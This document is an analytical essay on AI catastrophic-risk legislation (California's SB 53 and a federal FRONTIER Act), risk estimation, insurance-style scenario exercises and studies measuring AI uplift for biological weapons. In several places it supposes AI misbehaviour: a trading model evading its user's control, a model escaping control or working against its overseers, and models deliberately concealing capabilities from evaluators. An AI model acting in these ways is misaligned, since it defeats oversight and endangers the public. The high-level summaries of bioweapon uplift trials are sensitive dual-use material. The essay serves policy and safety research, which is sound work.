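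The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a stricter comparison because the public source must be something "other than a foundation model". Companies therefore cannot excuse their models by showing that each other's chatbots give the same answers. However, a web page that reproduces a chatbot's answer might count as a public source. If so, the exclusion for public information would cover more as people post more AI-written text.

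The main difficulty is that the exclusion applies to information, while the listed conduct is assistance. For example, a mechanic can help someone who is rebuilding a car engine from a published manual by picking out the pages that matter, noticing from a photograph that a part is upside down, and suggesting what to try next. No book contains this advice about the particular engine, even if every fact the mechanic uses is in print.

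A model can help with a weapon in the same ways. Organizing public material comes closest to what the law excludes. A company could argue that a summary of 40 published papers is substantially similar to the papers. A critic could answer that someone who could not find, understand or reconcile the papers has received something new. The committee's comparison between a search engine and a model that pulls the material together supports the critic. Correcting a person's mistakes is further from the exclusion, because the answer depends on that person's own results and appears nowhere else. Coaching someone through a long task is further still, because its value comes from many such answers in the right order.

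The exclusion is therefore an imperfect measure of marginal risk. A model can add a lot of risk without revealing a secret, for example by saving a novice months of failed attempts, and the law doesn't exclude that case. But it also doesn't exclude a case where the model reveals an unpublished fact that makes no attack easier.

The US House text of the FRONTIER Act comes closer to measuring marginal risk in one respect, because it replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". Fairly basic help could then count if people had no other way to get it. But unlike the exclusion that the bill copies from SB 53, this phrase does not rule out other AI models as the public source. A developer could argue that the help is publicly available once a rival has released an equally capable chatbot.

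### Five invented cases

| Invented case | Listed conduct? | Single incident? | Enough harm? | Within SB 53's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang directs a model to write ransomware, which costs its victims $3 billion | No | Probably, if the gang releases it once | Probably | No |
| Sixty people die over a year after separate conversations in which a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice | No | No | Not in any one incident | No |
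| A trading model evades its user's control and sets off a market crash that destroys only share value | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A chemical attack, planned with a model's expert-level help, kills or seriously injures 49 people | Yes | Yes | No, two people short | Not as an event |
| A model acting alone shuts down an airline's computers, and the cost is almost all lost business | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Unclear |

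The ransomware case does not meet the definition because the gang supervises the model, even though the loss is three times the threshold. The result could change if the gang told a model to extort money from companies and then left it alone for a week. The FRONTIER Act might cover even the original version, because it lists helping to develop a "cyber weapon" whether or not a person directs the work. The bill does not define that term, so it is uncertain whether ransomware qualifies. The model's help would also have to go beyond what is publicly available.

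In the chatbot case, a lawyer might argue that one faulty update led to all sixty deaths and was the single incident. The case would still not meet the definition, because giving bad medical advice is not among the conduct it lists.

The market crash would be harder to decide if it also reduced the value of bonds, which are debts and not equity, by $5 billion. The exclusion for equity suggests that losses on other assets can count, since legislators would otherwise have had no need to write it. A company could argue that an investor who still owns the bond has not lost any property.

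The developer probably would not have to report the attack with 49 victims to California as harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack would still be strong evidence that the model poses a catastrophic risk, because the same help could have led to a larger attack. If two more survivors turned out to have serious injuries, the total would reach 51 and the attack would qualify. It would also qualify, without any further victims, if contamination did more than $1 billion of damage to buildings.

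The airline case is the hardest. Suppose the airline loses $1.4 billion in sales over several days and spends $60 million restoring its systems, but no equipment breaks and no data disappears. The $60 million can fairly easily count as a loss of property, because the airline had that money and spent it. The lost sales are harder to count, because the airline expected that money but never owned it.

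The drafting history favors excluding losses from business interruption alone. The July 2025 version covered "damage to rights in money or property", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law covers only "damage to, or loss of, property". However, the act defines property to include intangible property and is to be construed liberally. The narrow reading seems somewhat stronger, but a court could go either way. Its decision would determine whether an attack that only interrupts business can ever meet the $1 billion threshold.

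### The FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act adds a test that the state laws lack. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who would judge whether the developers' precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The US House text defines this phrase as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each.

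The natural way to apply this is to multiply each possible benefit or harm by its probability and compare the totals. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it could cause is a pandemic that kills a million people. The Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million per death puts the harm from those deaths at $13.7 trillion. If the model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of the pandemic, the expected harm is $13.7 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. Doubling the chance to 1 in 500 raises the expected harm to $27.4 billion, and the model fails.

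An assessor would have to tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. They would also need to know how far the safeguards reduce the risk, what the model is worth to its users, and how much of that value a rival model could provide. Much of the information about benefits would come from the company that wants to sell the model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal, pointed out that no agreed methods exist even for evaluating a model's cyber or weapons capabilities, and measuring a capability is only the first step toward estimating a probability. Insurance prices might one day provide an outside estimate of the risk, but insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating it, according to a Fortune (2026) article in favor of the bill.

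The test would also have some strange results if assessors applied it literally:

- A model with $500 billion in benefits could pass with a 3 percent chance of killing a million people, because the expected harm would be $411 billion.
- Once a model passes, the test demands nothing more. In the example with a 1 in 1,000 chance, a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent almost $7 billion in expected harm, but the developer would not need it to pass.
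- All anticipated benefits count, but on the other side only catastrophic risks do. Billions of dollars in small frauds would not count as a risk, though an assessor might subtract them from the benefits.

Supporters see the lack of detail as a strength. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that fixed technical standards would soon become outdated and that competing verifiers can adapt. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, likes that developers and verifiers would answer to one public standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis themselves, although they have a strong incentive to release risky models.

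That objection is right about the release decision, because a developer would not need verifiers' approval before releasing a model, although verifiers would report at least every six months. Verifiers would still have a reason to be careful. They could lose their licenses if models they had assessed fell short of the standard, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But King notes that each developer would choose its own verifier, which could reward lenient ones.

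It is also unclear what would happen to a model that failed the cost-benefit test. The bill penalizes procedural violations, such as denying a verifier access or failing to respond to its report, but not failing the test itself. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) made a similar criticism of the earlier federal draft, under which a developer might not have had to act on an auditor's recommendations. The Commerce Department could address this by setting rules for when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise, the main way to force a failing model off the market would be the emergency power over imminent catastrophic risks, which does not depend on weighing benefits.

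## How the plausibility of an unprecedented event is estimated

The words "foreseeable and material" in the state laws and the cost-benefit test in the FRONTIER Act both require a judgment about how likely a catastrophe is. No AI catastrophe of the statutory size has occurred, so analysts cannot count past cases as they do for car crashes or house fires. They have to rely on indirect evidence: the steps an attacker would have to complete, the record of disasters without AI, expert opinion, and tests of what models can do.

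### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing in logic or nature rules it out. It is plausible if someone can describe a pathway to it, meaning the sequence of steps that must all succeed, and there is some reason to think that each step could. Its probability is a numerical estimate of how likely it is. In everyday speech "probable" means more likely than not, but a risk can matter at much lower probabilities. An attack with a 1 percent chance of happening each year is improbable in any one year, yet the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 40 percent.

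People often confuse these ideas when they argue about AI. Showing that a model can explain a dangerous procedure makes a scenario more plausible, but it doesn't establish how many people would try it or whether they could complete the other steps. A long list of obstacles can likewise show that a scenario is improbable, but the scenario may still be plausible.

### The pathway formula

Analysts can break the rate of a catastrophe into four factors:

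yearly rate of catastrophes = number of capable actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that every step succeeds × chance that the harm exceeds the threshold

A capable actor is a person or group with the motive and the minimum means to try. In scenarios where a model escapes control, running copies of the model take the place of attackers. The last factor is an exceedance probability, the chance that an event's harm exceeds a stated amount.

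All the numbers in this example are invented. Twenty groups each attempt an attack once in ten years, which makes two attempts a year. The attack has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, so the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. One successful attack in ten harms enough people to cross the threshold. If an AI model makes two of the steps certain to succeed, three uncertain steps remain, and the chance of completing all five rises to 12.5 percent.

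| Invented figures | Without AI | AI makes two steps certain | AI also raises the number of groups to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that every step succeeds | 3.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance that harm exceeds the threshold | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophes per year | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Average wait for one | 160 years | 40 years | 8 years |

The model quadruples the risk even though three of the five steps are as hard as before. Adding attackers matters as much as making each one more capable. AI help is nearly useless if one step has a 1 percent chance of success that the model cannot improve, because help with the other four cannot raise the chance of completing the pathway above 1 percent. Many disputes about AI and weapons are about whether such a step exists.

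The formula helps to lay out what is unknown as much as to calculate an estimate. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, their product could be up to 81 times too high or too low, although some of the errors would probably cancel out.

### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Multiplying five chances of 50 percent gives the right answer only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Real attackers differ in skill, which makes the steps correlated. Suppose that half of the groups are competent, with a 90 percent chance at every step, and half are incompetent, with a 10 percent chance. The average chance at each step is still 50 percent. However, the competent groups complete all five steps 59 percent of the time and the incompetent ones almost never do, so the overall chance is about 30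 percent, nearly ten times the 3 percent that comes from multiplying the averages.

The same correlation makes AI help matter less. If a model makes two steps certain for everyone, the overall chance rises from 30 percent to about 37 percent, whereas it would rise fourfold if the steps were independent. The increase is small because the competent groups hardly needed the help and the incompetent groups still fail at the other steps. A model that made the incompetent groups competent at every step would raise the overall chance to 59 percent. An estimate of uplift therefore depends on who receives the help and whether it covers the whole pathway.

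Attackers can also adapt by retrying a failed step, finding another route or choosing a less protected target. If a plan has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, three independent tries at each step would raise the chance of completing all five from 3 percent to 51 percent. But each retry takes time and money and gives the police another chance to notice.

The factors in the formula affect each other because attackers and defenders adapt. If AI makes a kind of attack more likely to work, more people may attempt it, including some who would otherwise have used guns or explosives. A near miss can lead suppliers to check their customers or developers to tighten safeguards, which lowers the chance that later attempts succeed. An analyst who changes one factor and holds the rest fixed can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

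### What past attacks show about size

A base rate is how often events of a given kind and size have happened. Enough terrorist attacks have occurred to estimate the last factor in the formula, the chance that harm exceeds a threshold. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analyzed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007.

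The sizes of these attacks have a heavy tail, so very large attacks are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Among attacks that killed at least 10 people, the death tolls fit a power law with an exponent α of about 2.4 ± 0.1. The share of those attacks that kill more than x people is roughly (x/10)^−(α − 1). With α = 2.4, about 10.5 percent (5^−1.4) of them kill more than 50 people.

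The same curve gives 4 percent for more than 100 deaths and 0.4 percent, or one in 240, for more than 500. A thin-tailed curve would fall much faster. For example, an exponential curve that also put one attack in ten above 50 deaths would put only about one in a trillion above 500. Legislators lowered SB 53's threshold from 100 people to 50. By a rough estimate from the original curve, about 2.6 times as many past terrorist attacks would exceed the lower figure. This estimate counts only deaths, while the act also counts serious injuries.

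The largest event in the record, the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749 people by the database's count, nearly six times as many as the next largest. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) had disputed the conventional view that such events are outliers, different in kind from ordinary attacks, in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. To estimate the probability of an attack that large, Clauset and Woodard removed the 2001 attack from the data, resampled the remaining events 10,000 times, fitted a curve to each sample and averaged the results. The estimated chance that any one deadly attack would be that large was 0.000027. Over 13,274 attacks, that implies 0.36 expected events, or about a 30 percent chance of at least one.

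Other curves fit the data about as well and gave estimates from 11 to 35 percent. The highest estimate had a 90 percent confidence interval of 18 to 67 percent. Forty years of data were not enough to determine which curve was right, because the curves differ most where there are fewest events.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as the one in 2001 between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19 to 46 percent if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and 4 to 12 percent if there were 400. The number of attacks affected the forecast more than the choice of curve did. This is one reason to ask whether AI will increase the number of attackers, as well as whether it will make each attack deadlier.

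### The limits of extrapolating from the past

The terrorism data end in 2007, so they cannot show how AI affects the risk. AI could increase the number of attempts without changing the curve, or it could change the curve. If the exponent fell from 2.4 to 2.0, the share of these attacks killing more than 50 people would roughly double, to 20 percent, and the share killing more than 500 would rise almost fivefold, to 2 percent.

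The statistical method assumes that one unchanging process generates all the attacks and that their sizes are independent. Clauset and Woodard conceded that this is unlikely to hold over the long term, because technology and politics change. The record also reflects past efforts to prevent attacks, so the figures hold only if those efforts keep working as well. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), the journal's introduction to the debate, reports that statisticians disputed the assumptions as soon as Clauset and Woodard's paper appeared. One published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objected to predicting rare events from history alone.

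The figure of one in ten also combines very different kinds of attack. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) reported that the power law still held within types of weapon and levels of economic development, though with different exponents. It did not hold within regions or tactics. Chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size. Applying the general figure to them would be a guess, and applying it to an AI model that escapes control would be a worse guess, because no terrorist is involved.

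A short record without disasters is weak evidence that they are rare. If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none for three years is still about 5 percent, so three years without one can rule out that rate with only about 95 percent confidence. Other evidence may make such a high rate very hard to believe, but the absence of catastrophes alone does not.

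### Forecasts, war games and capability tests

Researchers can ask experts for probabilities directly. Forecasters can consider factors that no database contains, such as a new safeguard or a change in terrorists' aims, and a survey shows how much informed people disagree. Researchers have used such surveys for risks including AI-assisted biological attacks.

Estimates of the chance of an unprecedented event are hard to check. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year, so anyone can check whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 3 percent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90 percent under the first estimate and 74 percent under the second. Ten such years would therefore favor the first estimate only slightly, even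 though the two differ by a factor of three. Skill at forecasting elections or prices may carry over to catastrophes, but a good record on common events does not establish that it does.

War games put people in the roles of officials, companies or attackers and have them respond as a crisis unfolds. According to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), the research organization RAND has run war games on loss of control and concluded that governments and others lack a common framework for analyzing and responding to the risk. This is useful evidence about preparedness, but war games cannot show how likely a crisis is, because their designers choose it. A game that begins with a model already outside its developer's control can still show how much worse the harm might get if nobody knew who had the authority to shut the model down, which is relevant to the last factor in the pathway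 formula.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, usually before its release. A test can show that a model can complete a particular step, such as finding a flaw in software. Researchers can also measure uplift on that step by giving some participants a model and others only the internet, as they have done in biology. Such tests provide the best evidence for individual steps in a pathway, and they are the only one of the three kinds of evidence that researchers can easily repeat with each new model.

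Passing a capability test is more informative than failing one, because a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been prompted in the wrong way. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that evaluators can test only for hazards they have thought of, using prompts and settings they have devised. They add that open-ended testing may not reveal abilities that a model deliberately conceals. Users may also find techniques after release that no evaluator tried. Even a perfect test would not show how many people want to carry out an attack or whether they can get the materials.

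### The terrorism insurance exercise

Each year the US government estimates the cost of disasters that have never happened. This practice began with terrorism insurance. The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and many then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Under the program, insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government pays part of the cost of a very large attack.

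The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains how insurers and the government divide the cost of insured terrorism losses. The government pays nothing unless the industry's insured losses from certified acts of terrorism exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer then covers its own losses up to 20 percent of its eligible premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. Payments stop once total losses reach $100 billion in a year. The Treasury can recover its money later through a surcharge on commercial policies. The program expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it.

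Each year the Treasury sends insurers a "data call", a compulsory request for information about their policies. Since 2017 it has included an imaginary attack, with a new scenario each time (Federal Register, 2026). Larger insurers must estimate what the attack would cost them, while small insurers are exempt from this question. Insurers are well placed to answer because they know which buildings, workers and businesses they cover. The Treasury estimates that the larger domestic insurers that responded in 2026 accounted for at least 99.7 percent of that group's eligible premiums.

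The scenario in the US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) combines a physical attack with a cyberattack. Terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over a cluster of data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, damaging eleven of them and an energy substation. At the same moment, malware disables a large cloud-computing provider throughout the United States. A quarter of the provider's services return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all after a week. Each insurer must choose the provider whose failure would cost it the most.

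Insurers projected losses of about $14.6 billion, including about $12.9 billion from cyber policies. The government's initial share was about $4.8 billion. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, came to about $1.5 billion. The difference comes largely from the cloud outage, which would interrupt business at companies far from the explosion.

These are estimates of insured losses, which can be a small part of the total. The Treasury cites an estimate that WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, caused $4 billion in economic damage, of which insurers covered $60 million. The 2026 exercise also leaves out lawsuits, fines and ransom payments.

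The Ashburn scenario's $14.6 billion is an insurer's total and can't be compared directly with SB 53's threshold of $1 billion. According to the instructions, the broadest effect on cyber policies is lost profits and revenue, and it is unclear whether the act counts these as loss of property.

More basically, the data call doesn't estimate how likely the attack is, because the Treasury asks insurers only what it would cost. The Treasury also supplies the facts that largely determine the cost, such as how long the outage lasts. In the pathway formula, the data call helps estimate the size of the harm but none of the other three factors.

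### A data call for AI

In their August 2026 essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the US government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Officials would write detailed scenarios, and insurers would estimate the losses. They argue that war games about AI do not produce systematic cost estimates, and that insurers have the staff, computing power and working habits to produce them. Insurers would also have reason to doubt lurid scenarios because their own money is at stake. Repeating the exercise every year would build skill among both officials and insurers. The entire terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

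The scenarios could also be useful apart from the estimates. A detailed account of how an attack succeeds shows where someone could have stopped it, and officials can act on that before anyone agrees on the odds.

The authors acknowledge that AI catastrophes might be much larger than a single terrorist attack, even global, and that one could set off others. An exercise large enough to cover them might be very different from the existing one. But they argue that the damage would often take familiar forms, and insurers can estimate the cost of a power failure or an epidemic without knowing whether AI helped cause it. This is a good answer for attacks on people and infrastructure, but a weaker one for a model that evades control and keeps causing new kinds of damage, because insurers would have no defined event to price.

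The terrorism program may be the wrong model for some of these risks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Treasury that the program was not designed for the particular characteristics of cyber risk and recommended a separate federal program for it (FDD, 2026). That objection applies more to how the program pays claims than to the scenario exercise, which would work without a promise of federal money.

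### Dark speculation

The earlier paper, *Dark Speculation*, makes the mathematical case for such an exercise. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They warn against treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. They use "dark speculation" to mean deliberately imagining catastrophes from the third group so that people can estimate their likelihood and cost.

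An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and where a different choice would have prevented the loss. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their figures with data from real events, publishes the result and starts on another story. Unlike the Treasury's data call, this procedure collects estimates of probability as well as loss.

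The model treats catastrophes as events that arrive at random. If N(t) events occur by time t, and each causes a loss Z, the total loss is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Let λ be the average number of events per year and ξ the average loss per event. The expected loss per year is λ × ξ. For events that have happened, an analyst can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the losses. For imagined events, both numbers come from the underwriters. The estimate of all the risk that people can know about is then the sum:

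expected yearly loss = λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

An analyst who does not speculate notices the imagined risk only with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate differs from the full estimate by (π − 1) × λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined). Since π is less than 1, this difference is negative, so the analyst underestimates the risk. With several kinds of catastrophe, the errors add up.

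To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a known kind of accident happens once in five years and costs $2 billion, for an expected loss of $0.4 billion a year. Underwriters judge that an imagined catastrophe would happen once in 50 years and cost $100 billion, which adds $2 billion a year and brings the full estimate to $2.4 billion. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of that catastrophe would, on average, estimate $0.9 billion a year, which is $1.5 billion less than the full estimate.

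The result depends heavily on the underwriters, because the formula compares the estimate of the analyst who ignored most of the speculation with the speculators' estimate, not with the true expected loss. If the imagined catastrophe happens once in 500 years, the true expected loss is $0.6 billion a year. That analyst would then be off by $0.3 billion, and the speculators by $1.8 billion. The model shows, uncontroversially, that leaving out real risks makes an estimate too low, but not that underwriters can reliably estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened.

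The authors address part of this problem. They allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these average out to zero, so the errors make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. They also consider that the storytellers may be too anxious. To guard against this, they keep the underwriters separate from the storytellers, so that the underwriters can assign a terrifying story a frequency close to zero. This helps only if the underwriters become more skeptical as the stories become more exaggerated.

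A more detailed scenario makes damage easier to estimate, but each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely. Underwriters would have to estimate the combined frequency of all similar events, and two groups could differ greatly on which events count as similar.

Heavy tails also complicate the mathematics, because the method measures uncertainty partly through the variance, or how widely losses spread around their average. A power law with an exponent of 2.4, like the one for terrorist attacks, has a finite average but an infinite variance. Real losses have some upper limit, so their variance is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the few largest events. If AI losses had a similar tail, the estimate would be least reliable for the largest disasters, which matter most.

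The paper lists further limits. Its basic model treats events as independent, but real catastrophes may cluster, for example after attackers discover a new technique, and damage to a power grid may spread to transport and finance. Publishing scenarios could give criminals ideas. An AI model working against its overseers might also avoid the actions they had prepared for and choose ones they had not imagined, so the authors suggest keeping some scenarios secret. That would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

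Under the paper's stopping rule, a government should pay for another round as long as the expected benefit, in better estimates and new ideas for prevention, exceeds the cost. The paper's model suggests that the early rounds are worth the most, because people who do not speculate systematically still learn about some of the risks over time. This makes a modest trial easier to justify than a large permanent institution.

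### Whether insurers would cover AI catastrophes

One objection is that insurers decline risks they cannot quantify. A reader of the AI Frontiers essay commented that insurers had already assessed the risk from AI and refused to cover it. The objection has some force, because an insurer needs an idea of both frequency and cost to set a premium, and AI catastrophes have no claims history from which to estimate either.

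Carpenter and colleagues reply that people regarded terrorism insurance as a lost cause in the autumn of 2001, but that it is now a thriving industry. Treasury figures support the claim about today's industry, in which insurers price a risk whose frequency nobody knows. A substantial majority of commercial policies include some terrorism cover, and premiums for it have made up only 1 to 2 percent of total premiums in the eligible lines since 2003.

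However, they did so under a law that requires them to offer the cover, limits their losses and commits the government to paying most of the cost of an extreme attack. The example shows that insurers can sell cover for a poorly understood risk when someone else bears the most extreme losses, but not that they would cover AI catastrophes without such support or that their prices would reveal the true probability.

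Losses in some scenarios would exceed even the government program's yearly cap. The US Treasury cites modeled losses of up to $625 billion, more than six times the cap, for terrorism with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, the same four kinds that SB 53 lists.

An insurer's refusal to cover a risk is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Insurers can cope with frequent losses if they are separate and predictable, as car accidents are. They avoid risks that could hit thousands of customers at once with no clear upper limit on the total loss, perhaps even when the yearly chance is very small.

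## Biological weapons made with AI assistance

A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism, or a toxin that an organism makes, to harm people. The first kind of conduct the state laws list is expert-level help from an AI model in creating or releasing such a weapon. Researchers have directly tested how much AI helps people with some of the biology involved.

The argument that AI could lead to such an attack has six premises:

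1. A person or group wants to cause mass casualties.
2. Missing knowledge or skill is what stops them.
3. An AI model supplies it.
4. They can get the materials.
5. They succeed in producing the weapon and releasing it.
6. The release harms enough people, or does enough damage, to pass the legal threshold.

Like any pathway, this one fails if any of its premises is false. Most of the research is about what AI models can supply. The evidence on attackers' motives and on releases of biological agents comes mainly from a few historical cases.

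### Past attackers and what stopped them

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had the motive, plenty of money and some trained scientists. Between 1990 and 1995, its members made what they believed were biological weapons and tried several times to spread them in and around Tokyo. Investigators have linked no deaths to these attempts, though the movement's chemical attacks were far deadlier. In the best-documented biological attempt, in 1993, the members used a strain of bacteria that makers of animal vaccines use because it is harmless.

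In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to US news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A National Research Council panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

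Attackers with both the motive and the skill to cause mass deaths seem to be very rare. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill many people but lacked the skill. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, if the FBI identified the right person, had expertise from a long career but probably was not trying to kill as many people as possible, since the letters warned their readers.

It is less clear that Aum failed for lack of knowledge. An AI model that reviewed the group's work might have identified the strain as harmless, but so might a careful reader of the scientific literature. Haste and secrecy may have contributed more to the failure, and an AI model would help little with either.

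The letters also show how an attack with few victims could still meet SB 53's damage threshold. Twenty-two victims would fall well short of the casualty threshold, but one FBI estimate put the total damage above $1 billion because the spores contaminated postal facilities and government buildings. If someone repeated the attack with a model's expert-level help, it might qualify on damage alone, as long as a court treated two batches of letters, mailed weeks apart, as a single incident.

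Few people would carry out a mass biological attack, but that is reassuring only while few have the skill. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would do it if able to. The expected number of attackers is 0.01 if 100,000 people have the ability, and ten if 100 million do. This is why researchers have focused on whether AI turns novices into capable biologists.

### What AI adds on paper

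The earliest studies used models that are now several generations old. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, groups of students without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots. The chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have done as well.

RAND and OpenAI each published a study with a comparison group in January 2024. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with one of two chatbots as well. Specialists scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the groups, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap. All the plans had serious flaws. The chatbots' refusals hindered participants, so the result partly reflects the safeguards of the time.

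OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some people in each group could use GPT-4, including a research version that refused fewer requests. The model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Even so, the larger gain for the biologists suggests that people need some expertise to benefit fully from a model.

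By early 2025, AI models were answering practical laboratory questions better than most specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot experiments with viruses. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models. The test measured the model's own answers, though, and a novice would still have to ask the right question and act on the answer.

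*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use models this way. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI models and with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computer task each, with or without AI, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants could use several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the models' answers.

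Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), a result reported as "4.16 times more accurate". Their accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high, at a little over 17 percent compared with about 5 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the novices look better than they were.

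The outcome was different on one long virology task, for which the researchers gave every human participant the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored slightly higher than the group with it, at 58 percent against 53 percent. This result is less reliable because the instructions left something out and the models sometimes refused to help. It still suggests that much of the help AI gives novices is in finding and choosing published material.

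In Anthropic's own trials in 2025, novices who had Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4 did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Opus 4. Trials of this kind have often had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic later tested biologists with doctorates, and those who had Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

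### What AI adds in the laboratory

Making a weapon takes more than a written plan, so some researchers have compared how people perform with and without AI in real laboratories. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular small protein. Those with AI did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to rule out chance.

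From June to August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters switched off.

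The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the scorers didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

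So few people in either group succeeded that the result cannot rule out an effect from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They later calculated that a trial with success rates as low as those observed had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favored AI modestly. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

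| Study | AI models | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2023 | Early chatbots | Students without scientific training | Questioning chatbots for an hour | No comparison group |
| RAND, 2024 | Two early chatbots | Small teams with mixed experience | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
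| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctorates | Written virus-reconstruction task | 1.97 times the score without AI |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | Written plans | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
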